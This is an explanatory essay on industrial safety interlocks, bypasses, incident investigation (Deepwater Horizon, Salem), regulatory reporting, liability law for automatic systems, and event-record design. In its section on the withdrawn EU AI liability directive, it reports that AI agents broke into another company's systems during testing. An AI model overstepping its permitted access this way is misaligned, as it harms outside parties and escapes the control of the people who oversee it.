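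A bypass can also change the decision logic without anyone noticing. Suppose technicians bypass one of three sensors in a system that acts when at least two report danger. The logic may treat the bypassed sensor as reporting no danger, in which case the system acts only if both of the others report danger. With the 1% miss rate used earlier for each sensor, the system then misses about 2% of dangers instead of 0.03%. If the logic instead treats the bypassed sensor as reporting danger, either of the others can trip the plant alone, so false trips become more frequent. Whoever authorises the bypass needs to know how the logic will treat the bypassed sensor.

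### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, later told a federal inquiry that the general alarm had been "inhibited". The gas and fire detectors still sent signals to the control panels, but the system would not automatically sound the alarm across the rig. He had asked about this roughly a year earlier and was told that the rig's leaders did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning.

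Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the arrangement was deliberate and followed maritime practice. The rig had hundreds of detectors, and the company did not want a minor local problem to set off the general alarm. An officer on the bridge was supposed to judge the signals and sound the alarm by hand.

This case is harder to judge than a technician's forgotten bypass. According to Williams, the people in charge of the rig had approved the arrangement. They had a real reason, since crews ignore alarms that are usually false, as the engineers on the Viking Sky did. They also had a substitute in the officer on watch. One could fairly call the arrangement a design choice rather than a bypass.

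This arrangement was weak because it always depended on a person with very little time. Gas alarms began to reach the bridge about two minutes before the first explosion, many of them close together. By most accounts, the officers sounded the general alarm only after the explosion. The rig's managers could have set the alarm to sound automatically when two detectors were triggered, as many fire systems do, which would have prevented most false alarms without relying on the officer. An earlier alarm might not have saved those who died, because most were working at or near the drill floor, where the crew already knew the well was out of control.

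Williams also described a clearer failure. One system was meant to cut electrical power to the driller's cabin if the cabin lost the air pressure that kept gas out. The crew had bypassed it, and a supervisor told him that it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet ran that way. A bypass left in place that long is in effect a new design, but it usually hasn't been analyzed as one.

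### Managing change and investigating incidents

OSHA's process safety management rule has required American chemical plants to carry out this analysis since 1992. The rule did not cover offshore rigs, but the Interior Department introduced a similar requirement for offshore operators in October 2010. Before changing the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a dangerous process, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, the operating procedures it affects, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The employer must also tell workers about the change and train them before the process restarts.

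The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. Swapping a failed sensor for an identical one needs no review, but changing its set point does. A required review may therefore be missed if the person doing the job does not recognise the work as a change.

OSHA's rule also requires employers to investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic chemical release or could reasonably have done so. A plant therefore has to investigate an interlock that failed at a dangerous moment even if an operator closed the valve in time. The investigation must start within 48 hours, and the team must include someone who knows the process. The report must list the contributing factors and recommendations. The employer must resolve each recommendation and keep the report for five years.

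### The failures at Salem

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown of Unit 1 at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey failed twice in four days. The first failure was a near miss of this kind, but nobody recognised it until after the second. The main account is the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983).

A reactor trip drops control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. At Salem, the power that held up the rods passed through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would release them. An automatic signal opened a breaker through a mechanical latch called the undervoltage attachment. The manual switch operated both this latch and a second device, the shunt trip, which could open the breaker even if the latch stuck.

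On 22 February an electrical fault set off many alarms while the plant was starting up. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the situation and decided to trip the reactor by hand. One of them accidentally pulled the handle off its switch and had to put it back. At almost the same moment, the water in a steam generator fell so low that the protection system sent an automatic trip signal, but both breakers failed to open. The manual trip came about three seconds later, and the operators did not realise that the automatic one had failed.

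The plant's computer had printed a sequence of events, a time-ordered list of signals, that contained the evidence. The company reviewed each trip but had no formal procedure for doing so, and it restarted the reactor. On 25 February both breakers again failed to respond to an automatic signal. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, but took roughly half an hour to recognise that the protection system had failed. After an NRC team arrived the next day and asked questions, staff went back to the printout from 22 February and found the earlier failure.

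Neither event injured anyone or damaged the plant. If each breaker had failed independently on one demand in 100, both would have failed together on one in 10,000, and the chance of two such failures in a row would have been one in 100 million, so the failures obviously had a common cause. The NRC found wear, dirt and a lack of lubrication in the latches, and thought that several of these had combined to cause the failures.

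Salem already had procedures that should have prevented this. Staff consulted a master equipment list to see whether a job affected safety, but the list left out the reactor trip breakers. They were supposed to ask the engineering department about unlisted equipment, but did not do so before maintenance on the breakers in January 1983. The work orders described the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality department never reviewed it. The station had no specific procedure for maintaining the breakers, and nobody had done preventive maintenance on them since they were installed.

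The failure of a breaker on the neighbouring Unit 2 in a test in August 1982 was a warning, as was a breaker failure on a real trip signal on 6 January 1983. Staff tested each Unit 1 breaker every two months, and both had worked in real trips on 20 February, two days before they failed. The λT/2 formula assumes that a test finds every hidden failure, but a worn latch may stick on one attempt and move on the next. The NRC's consultants therefore advised that a single failure in a series of test trips should rule out a new latch, however many successes followed.

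The operators on duty received little of the blame. The NRC called their response to the first event "prompt and fully satisfactory" and their response to the second reasonable, given their training and procedures. Later tests showed that they had some reason to doubt their instruments, because a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could light the alarm panel without causing a trip. The agency was harder on the company, which it considered willing to act on outside criticism but poor at finding its own faults.

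### Review before restart

Before Unit 1 could restart, the company had to write a procedure for reviewing every trip. Two senior supervisors would interview the people involved, collect the printouts and recorder charts, and note any alarm that had failed to sound. The operations manager could authorise a restart only if the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked as designed. Otherwise a safety committee had to investigate, and the station's general manager decided whether to restart. The NRC doubted that the supervisors could interpret the printouts well enough, so the company agreed to have an instrument specialist check each one.

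In July 1983 the NRC extended the idea to every American reactor. *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) told operating companies that, before restarting after an unscheduled shutdown, they must make sure they fully understood its cause and how the safety equipment had responded. They had 120 days to report under oath how far they complied. Plants with breakers like Salem's also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so that a stuck latch could no longer block the signal.

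A manual reset gives people the chance to find out what happened, but Salem's staff had that chance on 22 February and missed it. The review makes finding out a duty, because the reactor stays shut down until a named person has evidence that the protection worked. In a letter to the White House budget office, the NRC estimated that its new requirements would take 50,233 hours a year, roughly the work of 25 full-time employees. Spread over the whole industry, that is a small burden compared with the danger of running one reactor whose automatic shutdown doesn't work.

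Reviewing events one at a time can still miss a pattern. Both earlier breaker failures had occurred on Unit 2, and the company had treated each as a repair. According to NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency's analysts also looked at whether tracking trends could have predicted the failures.

### Reporting automatic actions to the regulator

American reactor operators must also tell the NRC promptly when protection systems act. The current rule, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, gives a plant four hours to report that its protection system acted while the reactor was sustaining a chain reaction, whether or not the trip was needed. Actions that were part of a planned sequence are exempt. The plant has eight hours to report the action of several other systems, such as emergency cooling and emergency generators, but only if the signal was valid. The eight-hour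 requirement therefore doesn't cover a spurious start of an emergency generator.

The reporting rules also cover missed actions. A plant has eight hours to report any condition that could have prevented a system from shutting down the reactor or removing its heat. It must also report plant behaviour that nobody yet understands, which is sensible because staff who wait for an explanation may wait too long. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions, much as a pilot may break operating rules, but must tell the NRC within an hour.

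As an exception, the failure of a single component does not count as a lost safety function if redundant equipment was available to do the job. The trip at Salem Unit 2 on 6 January 1983 would be reportable today because the protection system acted. The stuck breaker would not by itself require an eight-hour report, because the other breaker opened. This exception keeps reports of minor faults from overwhelming the regulator, but it relies on the operating company to notice that a minor fault might affect both breakers.

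The NRC is now revising these duties. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency wants to update the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine record-keeping. An earlier NRC draft would have dropped reports that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or duplicate information the agency gets in other ways. The final rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). Fewer reports could free inspectors for more serious matters. But at Salem, an outside team that was on site within a day of the second failure uncovered the first by asking questions, and the agency can only send a team if it knows that something has happened.

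### Analysing operations on the power grid

Equipment owners on the North American grid have similar duties but a different timetable. Under NERC's *PRC-004-6*, when a protection system opens a breaker on the main transmission network, the breaker's owner has 120 days to identify whether its own equipment misoperated. If several companies own parts of the protection system, they must notify one another so that each can check its own part. An owner that finds a misoperation but no cause must take at least one investigative step every two calendar quarters until it finds the cause or declares that it cannot. Once it knows the cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective plan or explain why no correction is possible or useful. The plan must consider whether the same fault could exist elsewhere.

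The standard defines a misoperation broadly, to include failing to trip, tripping too slowly and tripping unnecessarily. A relay's failure to disconnect a faulty line is usually discovered because backup protection opens other breakers instead, and those operations trigger the analysis. Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas, notes an exception for unnecessary trips that personnel cause during maintenance or testing on site. Owners therefore don't have to analyse every mistake made during this work, but maintenance can expose a design fault, as it did when workers opened the circuit breaker in Idaho.

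NERC also collects data on misoperations from the owners. *RD14-14-000 Order and 60-day comment request*, from the US federal energy regulator FERC, describes this as a way to correct underlying causes systematically. The pooled data can let someone outside the company see that the same type of relay is failing in several places.

Remedial action schemes, which can disconnect generators or customers across a wide area, come under a separate standard, PRC-012. The owner has to check whether the conditions properly triggered the scheme and whether it responded as designed. The owner also has to help determine whether the scheme solved the problem it was built for and whether it had any harmful side effects. These last two questions are important because a scheme can respond exactly as designed and still make matters worse, which an owner who checked only its response would miss.

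Grid owners have months for this analysis, while a reactor's operators must finish their review before restarting. The difference makes sense because a shut-down reactor is usually safer than a running one, as long as its cooling works, but a transmission line left out of service can overload its neighbours. The drawback for the grid is that a faulty relay may return to service within minutes and misoperate again before anyone has analysed the first event.

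### What the model depends on

Assigning duties in advance makes it much easier to tell who is answerable for what. In the pump room with three small lapses, a written specification would have recorded that the technician needed a 30-second warning. Someone would have had to check the maker's faster door against that specification, and a test on site could have shown that the pump drowned out the alarm. The paint in the passage might still have gone unnoticed, because few crews think of storing paint as a change to a safety system.

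These rules also require an inquiry when the machine acts or fails to act, whether or not anyone was hurt. Companies can therefore learn from events like Salem's, where the only loss was some production.

The model is weaker where companies check themselves. The owner of a relay decides whether it misoperated, and Salem's own staff decided that nothing was wrong on 22 February. A company can also follow procedures that rely on a false record. Salem's equipment list omitted the breakers, and workers who trusted the list could not have discovered the omission from it. Similarly, a signed bypass form proves that somebody approved the substitute, but it doesn't prove that anyone was watching the gauge.

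All these duties also assume that people can test the machine's logic and that it stays fixed unless someone authorises a change. A test in January is evidence about June only if the machine is still much the same by then. Investigators can check whether a scheme responded as designed only if someone wrote down what it was designed to do. A controller that keeps learning in service changes its own logic without any change request. IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

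The assumptions behind a safety system can stop being true even if its design stays the same. For example, Salem's latches wore out, and a remedial action scheme can become unsuitable when other companies build new lines and power stations around it. The re-evaluation every five years under PRC-012 helps, but a network can change a great deal between reviews.

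## Legal liability for harm done by an automatic action

A record of who had which duty helps an injured person work out whom to blame, but to recover medical costs or lost wages, the person needs a legal claim. Different kinds of claim have different requirements and can be brought against different defendants.

Suppose the pump room with the learned controller is in a waterworks on land, where maritime law doesn't apply. An electrician from an outside firm is working inside when a pipe leaks steam. The controller mistakes the steam for rising water and shuts the door after a five-second warning, crushing her hand. The maker had recommended a 30-second warning, but the waterworks company shortened it. The camera lens was also dirty, because an employee had skipped two weekly cleanings.

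### Five legal routes

The details vary between countries, but the main routes look like this:

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Any careless party, including the company, the maker and the person on duty |
| Employer's liability for staff | An employee was negligent in the course of their work | The employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong |
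| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was unusually dangerous, and that danger caused the injury | Whoever carries on the activity |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The maker, and often the importer or seller |
| Criminal negligence | A prosecutor, not the claimant, must prove serious carelessness beyond reasonable doubt | Individuals, and in many countries companies |

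In a negligence case, American courts often compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Lawyers call this the Learned Hand formula, after the judge who proposed it. Suppose the 30-second warning would let in more water during real floods, at an average cost of €500 a year, but would remove a 1% yearly chance of an injury worth €200,000. The expected harm is €2,000 a year, so under the formula the company was negligent to shorten the warning. A designer choosing a set point makes much the same calculation, but the court makes it after the accident, when an estimate of 1% may seem too low.

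A claim based on the dirty lens is harder to prove. The electrician has to show that the dirt made a difference, and the controller might have misread the steam through a clean lens too. The maker could test this by running the controller on clean images of the same scene, but the electrician could not. A claim against the operator in the control room would probably fail because five seconds was too little time to intervene.

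The employee who skipped the cleaning may have no money. Most legal systems therefore make employers pay for their employees' negligence at work. But this route needs a careless employee, and a controller isn't an employee. If the lens had been clean and the staff had followed sound procedures, the route would lead nowhere. (An American waterworks employee with the same injury would usually get workers' compensation without proving fault, but could not sue the employer for negligence. The employee could still sue the maker.)

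Courts apply strict liability to dangerous activities such as blasting, which can hurt people however careful everyone is. An automatic door is too ordinary to count as one. The gas system that killed the worker in Idaho is a better candidate, although a court might find that such systems are common and that a physical lockout makes them safe enough.

Product liability depends on whether the controller was defective, so in its strictest form the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This removes much of the difficulty that Matthias described, at least for compensation. American courts often reintroduce part of it by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. A maker can also share liability with the person at the controls, as when a Florida jury in 2025 ordered Tesla to pay part of the damages for a fatal crash.

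Courts can convict people who don't operate the machine, as a Swiss court did when it convicted managers after the Überlingen collision. German and Swiss law punish negligent injury as well as negligent killing, whereas English gross negligence manslaughter requires a death.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, a point the old directive left unclear. A controller sold before that date stays under the old rules. Under either directive, most claims expire ten years after the product first goes on sale, although safety equipment often stays in service much longer.

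A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A missed action can therefore count as evidence of a defect, as can a spurious one.

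To get the maker's records, the electrician must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Medical reports and a witness who saw the steam might be enough. The court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and the controller's log from that day. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the maker hands over a million lines of sensor readings, the court can require it to present them in a form she can understand.

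She still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the court will presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- She shows that the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

A further presumption covers complex products. Even after the maker discloses everything, experts may be unable to explain why the controller misread the steam. If the claimant's case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can presume the causal link in the same way. The maker may rebut all these presumptions, for example by replaying the recording to show that the controller never sent the signal to close.

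These rules give makers a reason to keep good records, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. If a maker's controller never logged its camera images, the maker isn't withholding them, so the first presumption may not apply. The electrician would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, which requires her to show that a defect is likely.

Matthias's lift maker, who blamed what the lift had learned since delivery, would also find it much harder to avoid liability under the new rules. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is in software still under its control. A maker that can supply updates has that control. Failing to supply an update needed for safety also counts against it.

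Under a defence similar to Matthias's argument, a maker is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This probably wouldn't protect the maker of the pump-room controller, because a test with steam would have revealed the defect. It might protect a maker whose controller fails in a way that no known test could have found.

The directive deals with the problem of many hands by letting the injured person claim the whole sum from one liable party. The waterworks' short warning would not reduce what the maker owes the electrician, though the maker could try to recover part of this sum from the waterworks under national law. The waterworks is normally outside the directive because it only uses the product. If the waterworks retrained the controller and put the altered version into service, a court might treat it as the manufacturer.

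The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data not used purely for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for money they lose because of the agent. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions.

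### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

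The delay matters to victims because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country has not yet put into law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for being late, but relying on either is slower and less certain than an ordinary claim.

National laws will also differ on some points. Finland gives makers no defence based on the state of knowledge. The Finnish and Swedish proposals also use less demanding wording for how much difficulty a claimant must face before a court presumes a defect. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this wording, so courts may have to decide.

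In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims, including those against companies that use AI systems. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The electrician therefore has new help in a claim against the maker but must still prove the waterworks' negligence under ordinary national rules.

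In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the idea. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also called the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. This answer misses part of the complaint, because the fines that regulators can impose on companies under the Act don't compensate the person who was hurt.

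Liability law may also fail to cover harm done during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) described responsibility for such acts as legally untested. A rule about products on the market is hard to apply when a system does harm before anyone has sold it. The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak therefore wants a liability law to cover testing and development.

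### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles some questions of liability before an accident happens. Every authorised self-driving vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the person at the wheel is immune from criminal liability for the driving while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light, the company is primarily responsible for the offence, according to the law firm SHMA.

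The person keeps other duties, such as having insurance. They must also take over when the car signals them to, and their immunity ends if they haven't done so by the end of the time allowed. The length of that period could matter as much as the four seconds that Boeing allowed its pilots.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates injured people without their having to work out who was to blame first, and can then claim against the maker. If the authorised company breaks a regulatory requirement and road users suffer loss, the government can also order it to provide redress.

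Of the laws described here, this one most clearly transfers responsibility from a person to a company, but it isn't fully in operation. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for self-driving taxi and bus services became available in May 2026, and that the government expected the first pilot services to carry passengers later that year. It also reports that a consultation closed in September on draft safety principles, which require vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The Department for Transport plans to implement the legislation in the second half of 2027, according to Auto Express.

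The Act's immunity is for people whose car can safely drive without them, so it would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, whose job was to watch a test car that still needed supervision. Drivers therefore need to know which kind of car they have, and from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a vehicle in the UK as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved it as such.

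### Why power cuts are different

Unlike an automatic door, a power failure can hurt thousands of people at once, so courts have limited who can sue an electricity company and for what.

The best-known American case is *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985). During the New York blackout of 1977, the water pump in a block of flats stopped. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, went down to the basement for water and fell on the dark stairs. He had a contract with Consolidated Edison for electricity in his flat, but the landlord had the contract for the stairs. New York's highest court held that the company owed Strauss no duty on the stairs, even though a jury in another case had found it grossly negligent in causing the blackout. The judges feared that liability to everyone in the city would be crushing. A dissenting judge objected that the court had not made the company show that it could not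 afford the claims.

The Texas cases concern a deliberate disconnection. In February 2021 a winter storm raised demand for electricity and caused a severe shortage. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered the companies that run the local lines to cut off customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. More than 240 people died during the freeze, and some estimates put the damage above $300 billion, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

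People ordered the power cuts in this case, but an automatic safety action still affected who lost power. Some circuits are connected to load-shedding relays like those that operated in Britain in 2019. The companies have to keep these circuits running as a last reserve, so they can't include them in the rotating cuts. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had put too much of their load on these circuits. The more customers are on them, the fewer are left to share the cuts, and some homes had no power for days. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had cut power to gas facilities that supplied the power stations, which made the shortage worse.

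Most of the defendants have escaped liability:

- In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has immunity from being sued. Four justices dissented because no statute makes ERCOT part of the government, as Texas Metro News reported.
- In March 2026 the court ended the suits against the power generators. This left in place a ruling that they owed no duty to supply homes and businesses directly, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm that worked on the defence.
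- An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the line companies owed no ordinary duty of care when disconnecting customers in an emergency, as The Texas Lawbook reported. Their tariff, the regulated terms on which they supply power, also excluded ordinary negligence.

The remaining claim was gross negligence by the line companies. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court found the plaintiffs' case inadequate but let them amend it (*In re Oncor*, FindLaw). Gross negligence in Texas requires an extreme risk and a defendant who knew about it but went ahead with conscious indifference to other people's safety. The court held that the companies' conduct in the first hours could not meet this test, because they had to obey ERCOT's orders without delay. Poor planning before the storm or the companies' conduct in the days that followed might meet it.

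The distinction is sensible because a company that fears a lawsuit from every household it disconnects may hesitate while the whole grid is failing, but that fear does not excuse a failure to plan. The storm's demand was also foreseeable, according to the plaintiffs' figures. The winter peak in 2018 was 65,915 megawatts, and ERCOT expected it to grow by 1,000 to 3,000 megawatts a year. Three years of growth at that rate would bring the peak to between 68,915 and 74,915 megawatts, and the actual peak was 69,692.

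The plaintiffs still face a difficult test because Texas courts presume that a company was not indifferent if it followed a guideline that plausibly required what it did. ERCOT writes many of those guidelines and can't be sued, so a bad guideline could cause deaths for which no court would hold anyone liable. Mikal Watts, a lawyer for 6,000 of the victims, told The Texas Lawbook that immunity almost guarantees that this will happen again. He has an interest in saying so, and lawmakers have since required generators to prepare better for cold weather, but preventing another disaster now depends almost entirely on regulation.

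The new EU directive would change little here. It treats electricity as a product, so a household may have a claim if a voltage surge destroys its freezer. An outage probably isn't a defect, because the company supplied no electricity that could be defective.

### Contracts that cap the damages

Business customers often agree to limits on liability when they buy protective software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that guards computers against attack. In July 2024 a faulty Falcon update crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia.

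CrowdStrike argued that its contract and Georgia law capped the damages. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case continue, including the claim of gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. Courts often refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence, so a finding of gross negligence may greatly increase the damages Delta can recover. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge's reasoning. Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and the judge had to accept that allegation as true at this early stage. Delta has withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The two sides were still exchanging evidence at the time of CrowdStrike's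 later filing, *Commitments and Contingencies*.

The passengers' suit against CrowdStrike did worse than Delta's, even though the passengers had no contract with the company to limit their claims. A federal court in Texas dismissed the suit because a law deregulating airlines blocks state-law claims about airline services, according to CrowdStrike's press release on Business Wire, *U.S. District Court Dismisses Class Action Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

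The EU directive forbids contracts that limit what a maker owes an injured person. That would help someone physically hurt by a faulty update, but not Delta, which is a company, or a passenger who only missed a holiday.

### Human oversight as a standard of care

Lawmakers often try to make AI safer by requiring a person to supervise it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites the EU's AI Act and a Californian proposal that would require a person to approve AI actions in critical infrastructure before they happen. If courts treated such supervision as the test of reasonable care, whether a company was negligent would depend on whether it had a supervisor. This test would be easy to apply, and it would keep someone in a position to stop the machine.

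Htin objects that supervisors often can't do what the law requires of them. He describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Although it had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a marked safe route. A law that requires what supervisors can't do turns them into what he calls a "liability sponge". Requiring prior approval would prevent a protective relay from working.

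He would ask instead whether the company gave the supervisor a workable job. The operating organisation would have to design the task around human abilities, show when the model is outside the conditions it was trained for, and train staff on failures. It might also slow people down deliberately, for instance by having them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The maker would be presumed negligent after an unexplained injury unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures.

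This is much better than counting supervisors, though Htin overstates one difficulty. He argues that when a person can't check a model's output, the burden of precaution approaches infinity and the Learned Hand formula breaks down. But checking each output is only one possible precaution. Nobody in the waterworks could have checked the controller's reading of the camera in five seconds, but the company could have fitted a cheap release handle inside the room, and a court can apply the formula to that handle without understanding the model.

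### Proposals for reform

Some lawyers would hold makers of AI systems strictly liable for all the harm their systems do. The preamble to the EU's product liability proposal, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, calls liability without fault the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly. Suppose 10,000 doors controlled by a machine-learning model kill one person a year despite every reasonable precaution, and the compensation is €2 million. The family bears the loss under negligence law, whereas under strict liability the maker pays and can recover the money by charging €200 a year for each door. The maker is also best placed to make the doors safer, because it can retrain one model and update all of them.

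Htin mainly objects that strict liability taxes innovation. The objection is strongest when the rule covers only AI. If nobody had to pay for the three deaths a year caused by the old interlocks, but liability added €200 to the price of the safer door, some owners would keep the dangerous one. Applying the same rule to both doors would remove this problem. Htin also thinks strict liability is poorly suited to systems that change, but the EU directive already makes manufacturers liable for failing to supply safety updates.

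A safe harbour instead protects companies that follow an approved standard. Htin cites a Texas law that shields developers who comply with a risk framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. Companies know in advance what they have to do, and those that do nothing lose the protection. But a company can follow a process and still build a dangerous machine. Salem's procedures for checking safety equipment failed because the equipment list was wrong. Standards for learned controllers are also much less settled than those for reactors. It would be safer to treat compliance as evidence of care that a victim can rebut.

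No-fault funds would pay victims without a lawsuit. New Zealand has compensated accident victims this way since 1974. A fund would suit the careful shipowner's accident, which may have been nobody's fault. The EU directive lets countries use such schemes, preferably without public money, when there is no liable party, or none that can pay. The main objection is that a company has less reason to prevent accidents if a fund pays for them. Charging companies with worse records higher contributions would help, but someone would then have to investigate each accident, which is part of the cost the fund was supposed to avoid.

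The most radical proposal is to make the machine itself a legal person, as companies are, so that victims could sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this status for the most sophisticated robots. It would give victims a single defendant even when many firms had contributed to the machine. But the machine would have only the money that others provided. If the maker of an automatic door put €100,000 into its controller's account and the door caused an injury with damages of €2 million, the victim could be left €1.9 million short while the maker's own assets stayed out of reach. Compulsory insurance for the maker or owner would also give victims someone to claim from, without shielding the maker's or owner's assets.

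## What a record must contain to reconstruct an action

A court can only order a maker to disclose records that exist. Many automatic safety actions last less than a second, and afterwards a closed door or an open breaker looks much the same whatever caused it. Someone therefore has to decide before the accident what the machine will record.

An action is reconstructable if a person who wasn't there can use the records to answer seven questions:

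1. What did the machine sense? Investigators need the readings that reached the decision logic, which may be false, as they were on Qantas Flight 72.
2. Which rule and software version applied? An update may have replaced the version that was running at the time.
3. Which set points and bypasses were in force? Design drawings don't show what a technician switched off last week.
4. What did the machine command, and when?
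5. What did the equipment do?
6. What did people see on their displays, and what did they do?
7. What would have happened otherwise?

Investigators have to calculate what would have happened without the automatic action, because it can't be recorded. For example, to find out whether a furnace would have overheated if its fuel valve had stayed open, they need a record of the temperature, the fuel flow and how fast both were changing.

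### Commands and movements

A log entry that reads "close valve" proves only that the logic sent a signal. At Three Mile Island, a control room light went out when a relief valve lost the electrical signal that held it open. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed.

A record of a valve closing is more useful if it contains the command, the reading of a separate position sensor on the valve, and the effect on the process, such as the flow through the pipe. If the sensor reads "closed" but water still flows, the valve leaks or the sensor is wrong. If the flow stops but the sensor still reads "open", the sensor is probably at fault. If the record contained only the command, both cases would look like a normal closing.

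### Before the trigger and between the samples

Many recorders write continuously to a small memory, overwriting the oldest data, and save its contents only when something unusual triggers them. This preserves data from before the trigger, which may be the only evidence of the cause. Once a breaker has opened, for instance, the current is zero whether lightning, a broken sensor or a technician opened it. A fraction of a second of data is enough to show a short circuit, but a slow fall in oil pressure may require an hour of data.

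The sampling rate also limits what a record can show. A recorder that took one reading a second would catch a 10-millisecond pulse, about the length of the brief signals at Salem, only about one time in 100. If it took a reading every millisecond, it would get about ten readings during the pulse.

A recorder can also misrepresent a repeating signal by sampling it too slowly. If it measures a 60-hertz current exactly 60 times a second, every reading falls at the same point of the wave and the current looks constant. The recorder needs more than two readings per cycle to detect the wave, and many more to show its shape.

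### Clocks

Suppose relay A disconnects a power line, and the sudden change in current makes relay B disconnect another line 8 milliseconds later. A's clock is correct, but B's runs 15 milliseconds behind.

| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Relay A acts | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Relay B acts | 8 ms | −7 ms |

B appears first in the log, by 7 milliseconds. An investigator who trusts the log will conclude that B's action triggered A's, and may blame B's owner for an event that began with A. Printing the times to the nearest microsecond would not help, because the clock would still be slow.

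If each clock may be wrong by up to e milliseconds in either direction, two logged times that differ by less than 2e can be in the wrong order. A record should therefore include how far each clock was from a reference when it was last checked, so that an investigator can correct the logged times. For example, if a clock was 15 milliseconds slow, an event it logged at 7 milliseconds before time zero actually happened 8 milliseconds after time zero.

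The investigator also needs the currents that each relay measured, because even a correct order of events doesn't prove that relay A's trip caused relay B's. Lightning could have set off both, with B taking longer to respond.

### Recording rules on the North American grid

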